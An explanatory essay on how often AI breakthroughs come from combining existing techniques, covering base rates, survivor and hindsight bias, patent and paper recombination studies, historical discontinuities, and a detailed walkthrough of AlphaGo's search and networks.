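# Base rates for AI breakthroughs that came from combining existing techniques

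## What counts as a combination, and which base rates matter

Many well-known advances in artificial intelligence combined techniques that researchers had already published separately. One example is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. Earlier Go programs chose moves by tree search, which meant playing out many possible continuations and comparing how each one ended. AlphaGo, described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), kept the search and added neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. Some networks suggested moves and others evaluated positions. AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion by five games to nil, a result that had seemed at least a decade away.

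If the parts of the next large advance have already been published, someone could in principle watch for others to combine them. How promising that is depends on a *base rate*, which is how often something happens in a defined class of cases. Forecasters use it as the starting estimate for a new case. For example, an insurer who knows only a driver's age starts from the accident rate of drivers that age. Combinations have two base rates that need to be kept separate, and they can easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

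### Components, combinations and jumps

A *component* is a technique, tool or dataset published before the system that used it. A *combination* is a system whose main novelty lies in joining components that nobody had successfully joined for that purpose before. The first working version therefore counts as new, even if others had tried the same pairing and failed.

The base rate depends mostly on how "main novelty" is read, because on a loose reading everything is a combination. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) describes an invention as technologies, old or new, that come together in a way not seen before. By that standard, the laser is a combination of reflective cavities, a material that amplifies light and a suitable light source. The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), a patent dispute over an electronic sensor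 on an adjustable car pedal, when it said that inventions are almost bound to be "combinations of what, in some sense, is already known". On this reading, close to 100% of breakthroughs are combinations by definition, so the base rate is of no use to a forecaster.

*CHIMERA* (Sternlicht and Hope, 2025) uses a stricter test. It collects examples of recombination from the abstracts of AI papers and counts only those that the authors explicitly present as central to their contribution. It also separates blends, which fuse several concepts into one method, from inspirations, where an idea in one field prompts a solution in another. Only blends are combinations in the sense used here, so a drone controller modelled on flocking birds would not count. Even with written guidelines, two trained annotators agreed only moderately on whether an abstract described a recombination at all, with a Cohen's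 kappa of 0.58 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Any count of combinations depends on such judgments, so a difference between 70% and 80% probably means little.

Combined parts do not always improve each other's performance. The Court's opinion in *KSR* describes a 1969 case about a paving machine with a radiant-heat burner attached, where the two did no more together than they would have done if used one after the other. It contrasts this with a battery from a 1966 case, whose electrodes worked together unexpectedly well even though earlier publications had warned against using electrodes of that type.

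Engineers can measure the difference with an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. Suppose a system scores 70 on a test with parts A and B, 45 with only A, 40 with only B and 35 with neither. A alone adds 10 points, B alone adds 5, and both together add 35, so 20 of those points come from combining them. Many ablations remove only one part at a time and never test the system with neither. In this example, engineers would then attribute 30 points to A and 25 to B, a total of 55 points when the whole gain is 35.

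A *capability jump* is a gain on a measured task clearly larger than the earlier trend would have given over the same time. For example, if scores have risen by 2 points a year, a new system that adds 6 points within a year counts as a jump, because it delivers three years of progress in one. A *discontinuity* is a larger advance, worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. Here, a gain of 40 points would be worth twenty years.

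The *delay* is the time from when the last needed component appeared to when someone first built a working combination. If one component dates from 2001, another from 2010 and the working system from 2014, the delay is four years, not thirteen, because nobody could have built the system before 2010.

### Two rates from one table

The *share of breakthroughs* is the fraction of all breakthroughs that were combinations. The *hit rate* is the fraction of all combinations tried that produced a capability jump. The counts below are invented. In them, a breakthrough is any advance that produced a capability jump.

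| | Breakthrough | No jump | Total tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 8 | 992 | 1,000 |
| Other new methods | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| All | 10 | 1,090 | 1,100 |

The share of breakthroughs is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The hit rate is 8 out of 1,000, or 0.8%. A simple identity connects them:

share of breakthroughs = hit rate × combinations tried ÷ all breakthroughs

With these numbers, combinations account for 0.008 × 1,000 ÷ 10 = 0.8, or 80%, of the breakthroughs. They dominate the list because researchers tried so many of them. The other methods had a higher success rate, 2% compared with 0.8%.

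The two rates are useful for different forecasts. The share of breakthroughs is the one to use when estimating whether the parts of the next breakthrough will already have been public. If that share is high, forecasters have a reason to watch published techniques instead of waiting for a wholly new idea. Estimating whether a laboratory that has just joined X to Y will produce a jump requires the hit rate, and an answer of 80% would be too high by a factor of a hundred.

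Whether a jump is likely to happen somewhere depends on a third quantity, the number of attempts. At a hit rate of 0.8%, a single attempt will almost certainly not produce a jump. But the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%, and in 1,000 attempts it is above 99.9%. We can therefore expect very little from any particular combination and still expect combinations to produce jumps regularly.

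### What a list of successes leaves out

Histories of AI record only the left-hand column of the table. A careful reader can use the 8 and the 2 to estimate the share of breakthroughs that came from combinations, but can't estimate the hit rate without the 992 combinations that failed. If researchers had tried 40 combinations, the hit rate would have been 20%; if they had tried 10,000, it would have been 0.08%. The list of famous successes would look the same in each case. *Survivor bias* is the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that passed some selection. Here it would lead a reader to conclude that combining existing techniques is a reliable way to make progress.

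The research literature does not fill the gap, because failures are rarely published. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) defines a negative result as a proposed method not predicting significantly better than existing methods on the relevant problems. Most failed combinations would fit that definition. McGreivy and Hakim looked for negative results in research that applies machine learning to the equations of fluid flow (*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, 2024). Of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both positive and negative ones, and none mentioned only negative ones.

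A comparison from psychology suggests that the methods don't work as well as published results imply. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of Registered Reports, a format in which a journal commits to publishing an experiment whatever it finds. Standard papers reported positive results 96% of the time, and Registered Reports 44% of the time. The gap may be a different size in machine learning, but the comparison gives an idea of how many negative results can be missing from published work.

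A complete log of attempts would solve the problem, and automated research systems now produce some of these logs. *DeepScientist* (2025) describes a system that generated over 5,000 research ideas and tested 1,100 of them. Of these, 21 succeeded, which is 1.9% of the ideas tested and about 0.4% of those generated. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a coding agent run 700 experiments on training a small language model, and Fortune (2026) reports that 20 of them, or about 3%, yielded improvements. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports one success from roughly ten ideas, but each idea only had to beat the one paper it started from.

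None of these figures measures how often combinations succeed. Karpathy's agent found small adjustments, and *DeepScientist* presents its successes as redesigned methods rather than combinations of old ones. The figures also count results that fall short of a capability jump as successes. They are useful mainly as a warning about how much a success rate depends on the definitions of an attempt and a success.

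Thomas Edison's light bulb has the same ambiguity. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* recounts that Edison combined thousands of filament materials with the rest of the apparatus before one worked. That is one success in one attempt if we count the whole project, but a success rate of a small fraction of a percent if we count each filament.

The denominator of the base rate should at least exclude pairings that nobody tried. A set of 100 ideas gives 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 possible pairs, most of them useless, like the essay's example of chicken ice cream. Researchers skip nearly all of the useless pairs without running an experiment. The hit rate among the combinations they try therefore reflects their judgment in choosing them, and it would fall steeply if they paired techniques at random.

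### Why a successful pairing looks obvious

After AlphaGo won, it was easy to feel that combining neural networks with tree search had been an obvious step. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overrate how predictable it was. Fischhoff (1975) studied it with short accounts of historical or clinical events, each with four possible outcomes. Some participants read only the account, while others also read a final sentence that presented one outcome as the true one. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been. Three of the four groups given the extra sentence were told a false outcome, so the study could separate the effect of being told an outcome from the effect of that outcome being true.

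The closest evidence on inventions comes from patent law, where an invention must not have been obvious to a skilled person at the time. In *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006), Mandel gave mock jurors the background to an invention and the problem its inventor faced, and some also read a sentence that revealed the solution. *A Nonobvious Comparison* (Mandel, 2016) summarises the results. For a baseball training product, 34% of those who had not seen the solution judged it obvious, against 71% of those who had. For a fishing lure, the figures were 23% and 54%. Instructions to beware of hindsight did not significantly reduce the effect.

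The jurors were laypeople judging simple products, and Mandel finds tentative signs that technically trained people may be slightly less prone to the bias. Attempts to replicate the original experiment have also had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* page, part of an online atlas of repeated studies, lists three replications, of which two failed and one, with 890 participants, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. For a related 1977 experiment on judgments about research findings, FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* page lists a single replication, with 608 participants, which succeeded with an effect of 0.40. The bias is probably real, but its size in any given setting is uncertain.

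The fact that all the parts of an AI breakthrough already existed is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have seen it coming. Similarly, the Supreme Court said in *KSR* that showing each element was already known does not prove a combination obvious, and that it helps to identify a reason that would have led a skilled person to join them. Trying harder to be fair does little to correct hindsight bias. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct what they could see at the time might help. In practice, that means looking for predictions and doubts that people wrote down before the result.

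### Five questions for every case

These difficulties suggest what to ask about each combination.

1. What were the components, and when did each appear? Without dates, the claim that the parts already existed is only an impression.
2. How long was the delay? A short one leaves little time for warning. A long one may mean that nobody saw the pairing, or that some unlisted ingredient, such as fast enough computers, was still missing.
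3. What do ablations show each part added? A system may owe most of its gain to one strong component and very little to the joining.
4. How far above trend was the result? Some famous systems may have arrived roughly on schedule.
5. What did people say beforehand? Only statements that predate the result can show that someone foresaw it.

### Five ideas from machine learning

A *neural network* is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, usually arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. To train the network, a program repeatedly feeds it examples, measures the error in its output and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. A trained network is a convenient component because it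 can be used inside a larger program like any other function.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a network. For the networks behind chatbots, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each word or word fragment of training text. A network with a billion parameters that trains on 20 billion fragments thus needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. More compute usually improves performance, so when a new combination also uses far more compute than its predecessors, part of its gain may come from the extra compute.

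*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score called a reward, and the training procedure makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. The hard part is often finding a trustworthy source of reward. In Go, the rules determine who won. In other tasks, the reward may come from a *verifier*, a program or model that checks whether a proposed answer is correct, for instance by running code against a set of tests.

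A *language model* is a neural network that learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next fragment of text. It produces new text by making one prediction after another. By itself it can only output text. A *scaffold* is ordinary software around the model that turns this text into actions, feeds the model information and calls it again. For example, when the model writes a search query, the scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input.

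A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Scores collected over several years form a trend against which a capability jump stands out. Scores also depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through better instructions, extra tools or more attempts per task. The same model might score 30% in a plain test and 50% a month later with a calculator and ten attempts at each problem.

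## How often inventions are combinations, and how often progress jumps

The U.S. Patent Office labels each patented invention with codes for the technologies involved, so patents are a convenient place to start counting combinations. Youn and colleagues did this for patents granted from 1790 to 2010.

### Technology codes as components

A code has two parts, a class for the broad field and a subclass for a particular process, structure or function. Code 505/160, for instance, covers superconductors that work above 30 kelvin and are used for measuring or testing. The system has 474 classes and about 161,000 codes. An examiner gives each patent at least one code, and uses only codes relevant to what is new about the invention. A patent on a bicycle gear would not get codes for the saddle and the tyres. When no existing code fits, the patent office creates one and relabels older patents that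 used the same technology, so the same set of codes covers the whole period.

By this measure, 77% of the patents combine at least two technologies. In the nineteenth century, nearly half of all patents had only one code. That proportion fell steadily through the twentieth century and is now about 12%.

A patent with several codes may repeat the combination in an earlier patent, so Youn and colleagues also counted distinct sets of codes. Suppose five patents have the codes A, AB, AB, CDE and E. They contain four distinct sets, since the third patent repeats the second. In the actual patent record, every 100 additional patents added about 60 new sets, and that ratio hardly changed in almost two hundred years. But new codes appeared much more slowly after about 1870, and since then inventors have worked almost entirely with technologies that already had codes.

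The 60% figure counts novelty generously. A patent that adds one code to a familiar set of five counts as a new set, and so does the first patent to carry a single new code by itself. Both percentages also cover all patents, important or trivial, so they measure the share of inventions that are combinations, which may differ from the share of breakthroughs that are. Patent records also leave out failed attempts, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

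### Stated combinations in AI papers

CHIMERA, a database of recombinations that Sternlicht and Hope built from the abstracts of AI papers, is more directly relevant. Two annotators with scientific doctorates labelled 580 abstracts, and a specialist in language processing reviewed their work. Sternlicht and Hope used 364 of these abstracts to train an existing language model further, so that it could find the most prominent recombination in an abstract, if there was one. They then ran the model on AI abstracts from 2019 to 2024 and obtained 28,164 recombinations, of which 18,586 were blends and the rest inspirations.

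Only 9.6% of the blends joined ideas from different disciplines, compared with 54.1% of the inspirations. The disciplines are broad, so a blend of image recognition and language processing counts as within computer science. Even so, the most common kind of blend, with 4,329 examples, joined two ideas from computer vision. This suggests that most of the parts of the next combination in AI are probably in AI's own literature.

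The extraction makes mistakes. A second language model judged about 81% of a sample of 2,000 examples to be correct, and its verdicts agreed well with those of a doctoral student who had checked 100 examples by hand. Many errors were vague rather than false, such as a blend of "real" with "synthetic humans". This check doesn't cover the recombinations that the extraction model missed, which also make a count less accurate. On the labelled test abstracts, where both kinds of error lower the score, the extraction model scored 0.45 out of 1 at identifying the recombination. One human annotator scored about 0.65 when measured against the other.

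Sternlicht and Hope do not report how many abstracts the model processed, so we cannot convert the 18,586 blends into a share of AI papers. If each blend came from a different abstract, the share would be about 19% for 100,000 abstracts and under 5% for 400,000.

The annotated sample does have a known total, and 200 of its 580 abstracts (34%) contained a blend. This isn't a base rate either, because Sternlicht and Hope first filtered the abstracts for keywords such as "combine", "hybrid" and "fusion" to get plenty of training examples. The 34% is therefore the share among abstracts likely to mention a combination. Knowing how common the keywords are wouldn't be enough to correct it, because some combinations appear without them. About 13% of the examples in the full database came from abstracts with none of the listed words.

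### Does a finer description make everything a combination?

Any high share of breakthroughs attributed to combination may only reflect a loose definition of "combination". Described in enough detail, even a neural network is a combination of multiplication and addition.

Patent codes describe the same inventions at two levels of detail, so they can be used to test how much the share of combinations depends on the level chosen. Youn and colleagues found that in about 44% of the patents with several codes, all the codes belonged to one class. If examiners had only the 474 classes, each of those patents would have a single component, and the share of patents that are combinations would fall from 77% to roughly 43% (0.77 × 0.56), even though the inventions would be the same. The patent on recombinant DNA, which they give as an example of an undeniable breakthrough, has 24 codes, 20 of them from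 one class, so it combines 24 components at the finer level and at most five at the coarser one.

The objection holds for the percentages. A figure like 77% reflects the classification system as much as invention itself, so it isn't a valid estimate for AI.

The best approach is to fix the level of description before counting, and to choose a level at which some inventions would not count as combinations. For AI, that means counting only published components that others could use as a unit. Tree search qualifies, but multiplication doesn't, because it has been available throughout the history of computing and so can't help explain why a system appeared in one year rather than another.

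At this level, many papers don't count as combinations. CHIMERA's annotators found no recombination in 311 of their 580 abstracts, more than half, even though the keywords used to select them favoured combinations. Some of those papers may have combined existing techniques without emphasising it.

The reply works only if the level of description is fixed in advance. Someone who already knows that a system succeeded can describe it as three familiar techniques or as one new design, whichever suits their argument. Publication dates limit this freedom because other people can check them.

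### More pairs than anyone can try

A set of *n* ideas has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. That is 4,950 pairs for 100 ideas and 19,900 for 200, so doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

The economist Martin Weitzman built a model of innovation on this arithmetic in 1998. Its main assumption is that a successful pair becomes a new idea, which can then pair with all the others. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example that starts with 100 ideas, where 1% of pairs are useful. The first 4,950 pairs yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untested, and these yield another 61. Growth looks modest for several rounds and then explodes, with 153 million pairs to test by the sixth round.

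At that point there are more combinations than anyone could afford to test. If testing one pair cost a million dollars, the entire output of the U.S. economy in 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests. From then on, the number of combinations tried depends on research effort, and adding more ideas doesn't increase it.

The example holds the hit rate at 1% for ever, which is convenient but implausible. The essay also describes a 2021 model by the economist Charles Jones in which success gets harder. Each combination has a productivity drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, and it counts as progress only if it beats the best so far. When the best so far is at zero, one combination in two is an improvement, and when it is one standard deviation above zero, one in six is. At five standard deviations, researchers would have to try more than three million combinations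 to expect one improvement.

Those numbers depend on the bell curve, which has very few extreme values, and on random choice, which is not how researchers work. Still, it seems right that a hit rate depends on how good the existing methods already are, so a rate measured when a field was young will probably be too high for the same field later. Neither model estimates the rate in AI. A better source is controlled tests of many AI techniques, in which researchers try one modification after another on the same system.

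### Are unusual pairings better bets?

Researchers can try only a small fraction of the pairs, so it matters which ones they choose. In 2013, Uzzi and colleagues studied this using 17.9 million scientific papers published between 1955 and 2005. They treated a pair of journals cited in a paper as unusual if other papers rarely cited the two together. Papers with unusual pairings tended to receive more citations, according to the summary in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025). The literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) adds that the high-impact papers tended to blend familiar and unfamiliar knowledge.

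Patents suggest that novelty is a gamble. In 2001 Lee Fleming analysed 17,264 U.S. patents. As Bazzichi and colleagues report the result, new components and new combinations produced *less* useful inventions on average, but the outcomes varied more, with more failures and more openings for a breakthrough. (Li, Lin and Wu give a sunnier summary of the same study, in which wider recombination went with more citations.)

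New combinations of techniques can be less useful on average than familiar ones and still produce more breakthroughs, if their usefulness varies more. As an invented example, suppose the usefulness of familiar combinations follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while new combinations average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 2. If a breakthrough needs a usefulness above 4, about 0.003% of familiar combinations and 1.2% of new ones exceed that. A familiar combination is the better choice for someone who wants a decent result from the next project, even though a new one is almost 400 times as likely to produce a breakthrough.

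Li and colleagues dispute that unusual pairings lead to breakthroughs at all. They argue that citations measure how much people use a piece of work, not whether it changed what they think. They instead use a disruption index, which is high when later papers cite the new work and stop citing the older work it drew on. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, in the top 1%. The 2001 draft of the human genome scores −0.005, because it extended existing knowledge rather than replacing it.

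Across 41 million papers from 1965 to 2024, those with more unusual pairings tended to be less disruptive. The pattern held across fields, periods and team sizes, and even between versions of the same paper. Li and colleagues also interviewed twenty scientists and identified ten landmark papers, which on average ranked in the top 1% for disruption. Each had displaced a dominant idea in its own field.

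Two smaller studies in their review had similar results. Fontana and colleagues found no strong link in 230,000 physics papers between unusual pairings and recognised breakthroughs such as Nobel Prize-winning work. Among 2,384 nanotechnology patents, Kaplan and Vakili found that those that opened a new topic came more often from search within a single domain.

This is good evidence against the idea that scientific revolutions usually come from distant pairings, but much weaker evidence against combinations in general. A paper can combine two techniques from its own field, have entirely conventional citations and still replace the old way of doing things. More than 90% of the blends in CHIMERA stay within one discipline, so most combinations in AI may be of this kind.

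Disruption scores are also a poor measure of capability jumps. The draft human genome let biologists do work they could not do before, yet its score is below zero. A new AI system could beat every earlier result on a benchmark and still score low because its users kept citing the techniques it combines.

### How often technology trends jump

None of the evidence so far measures jumps in progress. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, looked for them in about 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results.

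For each new record, the researchers fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to the earlier data and calculated how many years the old trend would have needed to reach it. They called a discontinuity large if that was more than a hundred years. Grace then judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for a departure from it to mean much, and if so, called the discontinuity robust.

The size of a jump depends on which curve is used to project earlier progress. Over roughly a thousand years, the power of explosives relative to the same weight of TNT rose from about 0.5 to 2, doubling every 500 years. In 1945 nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. At the old pace that would have taken 11 more doublings, or around 5,600 years. If progress had instead been linear, it would have taken three million years. The jump is enormous either way, but in other cases the choice of curve determines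 whether the jump looks large. The SS Great Eastern, a steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the steeper curve that warship sizes had been following.

Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the Great Eastern
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
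- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- the first intercontinental missile
- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987

Another five events were robustly ahead of trend by ten to a hundred years. A further 48 were at least ten years ahead, but their trends were too noisy or too short to be sure.

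| Large, robust discontinuities | All trends | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Average number per trend per year | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Share of new data points | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Share of total progress | 14% | 38% |

The first row means that a given trend has about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any year, so somebody following 100 trends for ten years would expect to see one. The last row is consistent with this because it measures the share of total progress that came from large jumps, not how often they happened. Large jumps are rare, but each is so large that together they supplied about a seventh of all the progress in the average trend.

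Both figures are best read as upper bounds for an ordinary trend. AI Impacts was looking for discontinuities and offered a bounty for suggestions, so its collection is full of trends that somebody already suspected of jumping. A random sample would presumably contain fewer discontinuities. The trends also overlap. Four of the ten events come from three measures of how fast people, messages or weapons could cross the Atlantic.

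The yearly rate could also be too low for a fast-moving field, because it is averaged over trends that often include long, slow centuries, and most of the discontinuities came after 1800. For AI, the 14% share of progress is probably a more useful starting point, though the same warning about how the trends were chosen applies.

Grace does not sort the ten events by whether they combined existing techniques, and her descriptions suggest a mixture. The pyramid, the ship and the gun were mostly much bigger versions of familiar things. Nuclear weapons depended on newly discovered physics, and the superconductor was a new material. The yearly rate therefore includes jumps from any cause, so it doesn't measure how often combinations succeed.

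Transatlantic flight suggests one way a combination could turn gradual improvements into a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed that record-breaking liners reached in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But no aeroplane could fly the required 1,600 miles or so until 1919, and by then aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the ships. Sixteen years of steady gains in aeroplane speed therefore appeared in the transatlantic record on a single day, once aeroplanes had enough range to make the crossing. Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern, and Grace argues that someone comparing the speeds of rockets and aeroplanes could have predicted that jump. Similarly, one component of an AI system might improve for years with no visible effect on a task,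 until another component becomes good enough for the first to be used.

Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a substantial discontinuity. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a 2008 point four years ahead of the trend stands out. Leads of that size are far below the threshold for a large discontinuity, but they could still count as capability jumps. Two trends are too few to show that AI progresses more smoothly than other technologies, and the study predates most of the systems people now consider AI breakthroughs.

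Jumps may also help predict later progress. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. The ceramic superconductor was one such case, since related materials soon raised the record from above 90 kelvin to about 125. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect progress to be faster afterwards than before.

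## Go programs that joined tree search with neural networks

Programmers had been joining tree search with learned scoring of positions for more than fifty years before AlphaGo. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers program that looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces each side had. The program adjusted the weights as it played. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, used a small neural network instead of a weighted sum in TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself. Silver and colleagues describe TD-Gammon's play as superhuman.

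### Why Go resisted search

By 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, programmers had a method that worked reliably for chess, checkers and Othello but not for Go. A program would search as many moves ahead as the computer's speed allowed, then score the positions it reached.

One obstacle for Go programs was the number of possible move sequences. Chess has about 35 legal moves per position and 80 turns per game, or roughly 35⁸⁰ (10¹²⁴) sequences. Go has about 250 legal moves per position and 150 turns per game, or roughly 10³⁶⁰ sequences.

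Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, consider scoring positions the bigger problem. A chess program can estimate who is ahead by adding up the values of the pieces. In Go, a position's value depends on which groups of stones will eventually be captured, which may not be settled until the game ends. David Levy, a chess master who had worked on game-playing programs for decades, adds in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that Go experts couldn't explain their judgments except by saying, for example, that one side had "better shape", which programmers couldn't turn into code.

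*Monte Carlo tree search*, which researchers introduced in 2006, plays random moves from a position to the end of the game instead of scoring the position. The program records who won and repeats this many thousands of times. If random games after move A end in a win 73% of the time, and those after move B 54% of the time, A is probably better. The program also keeps a tree of the moves it has tried and runs more of its simulations from the promising ones.

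Go programs improved quickly after that. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* lists the ranks that Zen, one of the best programs, reached on KGS, an online Go server. Zen rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012, on an amateur scale that runs from 1 to 7 dan. But by 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues reported that progress had slowed.

### One AlphaGo simulation, step by step

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two kinds of network. The *policy network* gives each legal move a probability, P. DeepMind, the Google laboratory that built AlphaGo, trained this network to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs. The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win).

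The value network was harder to train. When it was trained on complete human games, it memorised them, and its error was 0.19 on training positions but 0.37 on new ones. So DeepMind used reinforcement learning to strengthen a copy of the policy network, had that copy play 30 million games against itself, and trained the value network on only one position from each game. The error on new positions fell to 0.234, almost the same as on the training positions.

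AlphaGo also has a much simpler move predictor that picks a move in two millionths of a second, about 1,500 times faster than the policy network. It is accurate enough for *rollouts*, which are simulated games played to the end.

For every move in its tree, AlphaGo stores the move's probability (P), the number of simulations that have tried it (N) and its average result (Q). Each simulation has four steps.

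1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + u. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), so it favours moves that the policy network likes and that the search has rarely tried. In full, u = c × P × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + N), where c is a constant that DeepMind set to 5.
2. **Expansion.** The program eventually reaches the edge of the tree. Once enough simulations have reached the same place, it adds the new position to the tree, and the policy network supplies a P for each move from there.
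3. **Evaluation.** The value network gives the position at the edge a value v. A rollout from the same position gives a result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The program combines them as V = (1 − λ)v + λz. DeepMind set λ to 0.5, so both count equally.
4. **Backup.** The program goes back along the path it followed, adds one to the N of each move and includes V in each move's average, Q.

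When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

In an invented example, a position has three legal moves and the search has run 100 simulations from it. The bonus is then 5 × √100 × P/(1 + N), which equals 50 × P/(1 + N).

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus u | Q + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 79 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.32 | 19 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.04 | 2 | −0.60 | 0.67 | 0.07 |

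The program selects move B because the search has already tried move A four times as often, even though A has the better average and the higher probability. Suppose the simulation reaches a position that the value network scores at 0.4, and the rollout ends in a loss. Then V = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.3. Move B's average falls from 0.10 to 0.08 and its total from 0.90 to about 0.85. B's total is still the highest, so the next simulation also starts with B. If B keeps doing badly, its total will soon drop below A's.

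AlphaGo played better when the original policy network guided its search than when a copy improved through reinforcement learning did, even though the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. A component's strength on its own was therefore a poor guide to its value in the combination.

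### The precursors

Other Go programs had already combined search with learned move prediction or neural networks. NeuroGo, from 1996, combined a neural network with the older, chess-style search and played reasonably well on a small board. By 2007, Crazy Stone was using a simple learned predictor to guide Monte Carlo tree search. That predictor guessed 35% of expert moves correctly, and a small neural network from 2008 did about as well, but neither played well without search.

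The networks then became larger. In 2012 a large, deep network won a major image-recognition contest, and a Go board can be treated as a 19 × 19 image. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained networks of different sizes on 160,000 games. The smallest, with three layers, predicted 37.5% of moves and won 3.4% of its games against GnuGo, an older search program. The largest, with twelve layers, predicted 55% and won 97% without using any search. A moderate improvement in prediction therefore made a large difference in play.

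The researchers then added Monte Carlo tree search, which was difficult because the network was much slower than the search. The network took 0.15 seconds to evaluate a batch of 128 positions, while the search ran about 47,000 simulated games a second. So they let the search continue and added the network's output whenever it arrived. The combined program beat the network alone in 87% of games with 100,000 simulations per move, and in 68% with 10,000.

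This was ten months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015. Four of AlphaGo's authors wrote the 2014 paper, so it is best seen as an early stage of the same project. Clark and Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, independently trained a smaller network, described in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014). It predicted 44% of moves on one set of games and 41% on another, and it consistently beat GnuGo. They also anticipated the combination with search, writing that pattern recognition might close the gap with humans if a program used it to discard most moves and then searched only the rest.

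In November 2015, *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-Term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) described Facebook's program darkforest. Its network reached 3 dan on KGS by itself and 5 dan with tree search. The search waited for the network's output, and with only 1,000 simulations per move the combination beat the network alone in 85% of games.

At least two teams had built a working combination of tree search and neural networks before AlphaGo's results appeared in January 2016, and a third had suggested one. In Conn (2016), *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, the AI researcher Bart Selman nonetheless called AlphaGo "the first clear hybrid of deep learning with an algorithmic search method".

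If we count the deep networks of 2012 as the last component to arrive, the first working combination took about two years and AlphaGo's victory took three. If any neural network counts as the same component, the last to arrive was Monte Carlo tree search in 2006, and the delay was more than eight years. The shorter figure seems more useful, since the small networks of 2006 were too weak for the combination to do what AlphaGo did.

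### What each part contributed

AlphaGo lost one of its 495 games against other programs. When it gave its opponents four free moves at the start, it still beat Crazy Stone in 77% of games and Zen in 86%. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Tens of millions of people watched the match live, according to *The Concept of ‘Cat Face’* (Taylor, 2016).

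DeepMind also tested AlphaGo with parts removed, running every version on the same machine with five seconds per move. It reported the results as *Elo ratings*, which turn win rates into a scale of playing strength. A player rated 230 points above another should win about 79% of their games. On this scale Fan Hui had 2908 points, Crazy Stone 1929 and Zen 1888.

| How the search judged positions | With policy network | Without policy network |
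|---|---|---|
| Value network and rollouts | 2890 | 2077 |
| Rollouts only | 2416 | 1457 |
| Value network only | 2177 | 1655 |

The policy network without any search scored 1517. Search with neither network, guided by a simpler move predictor, scored 1457. Together, the policy network and search scored 2416, about 900 points more than either scored alone. This is strong evidence that the gain came from combining them and not mainly from either part.

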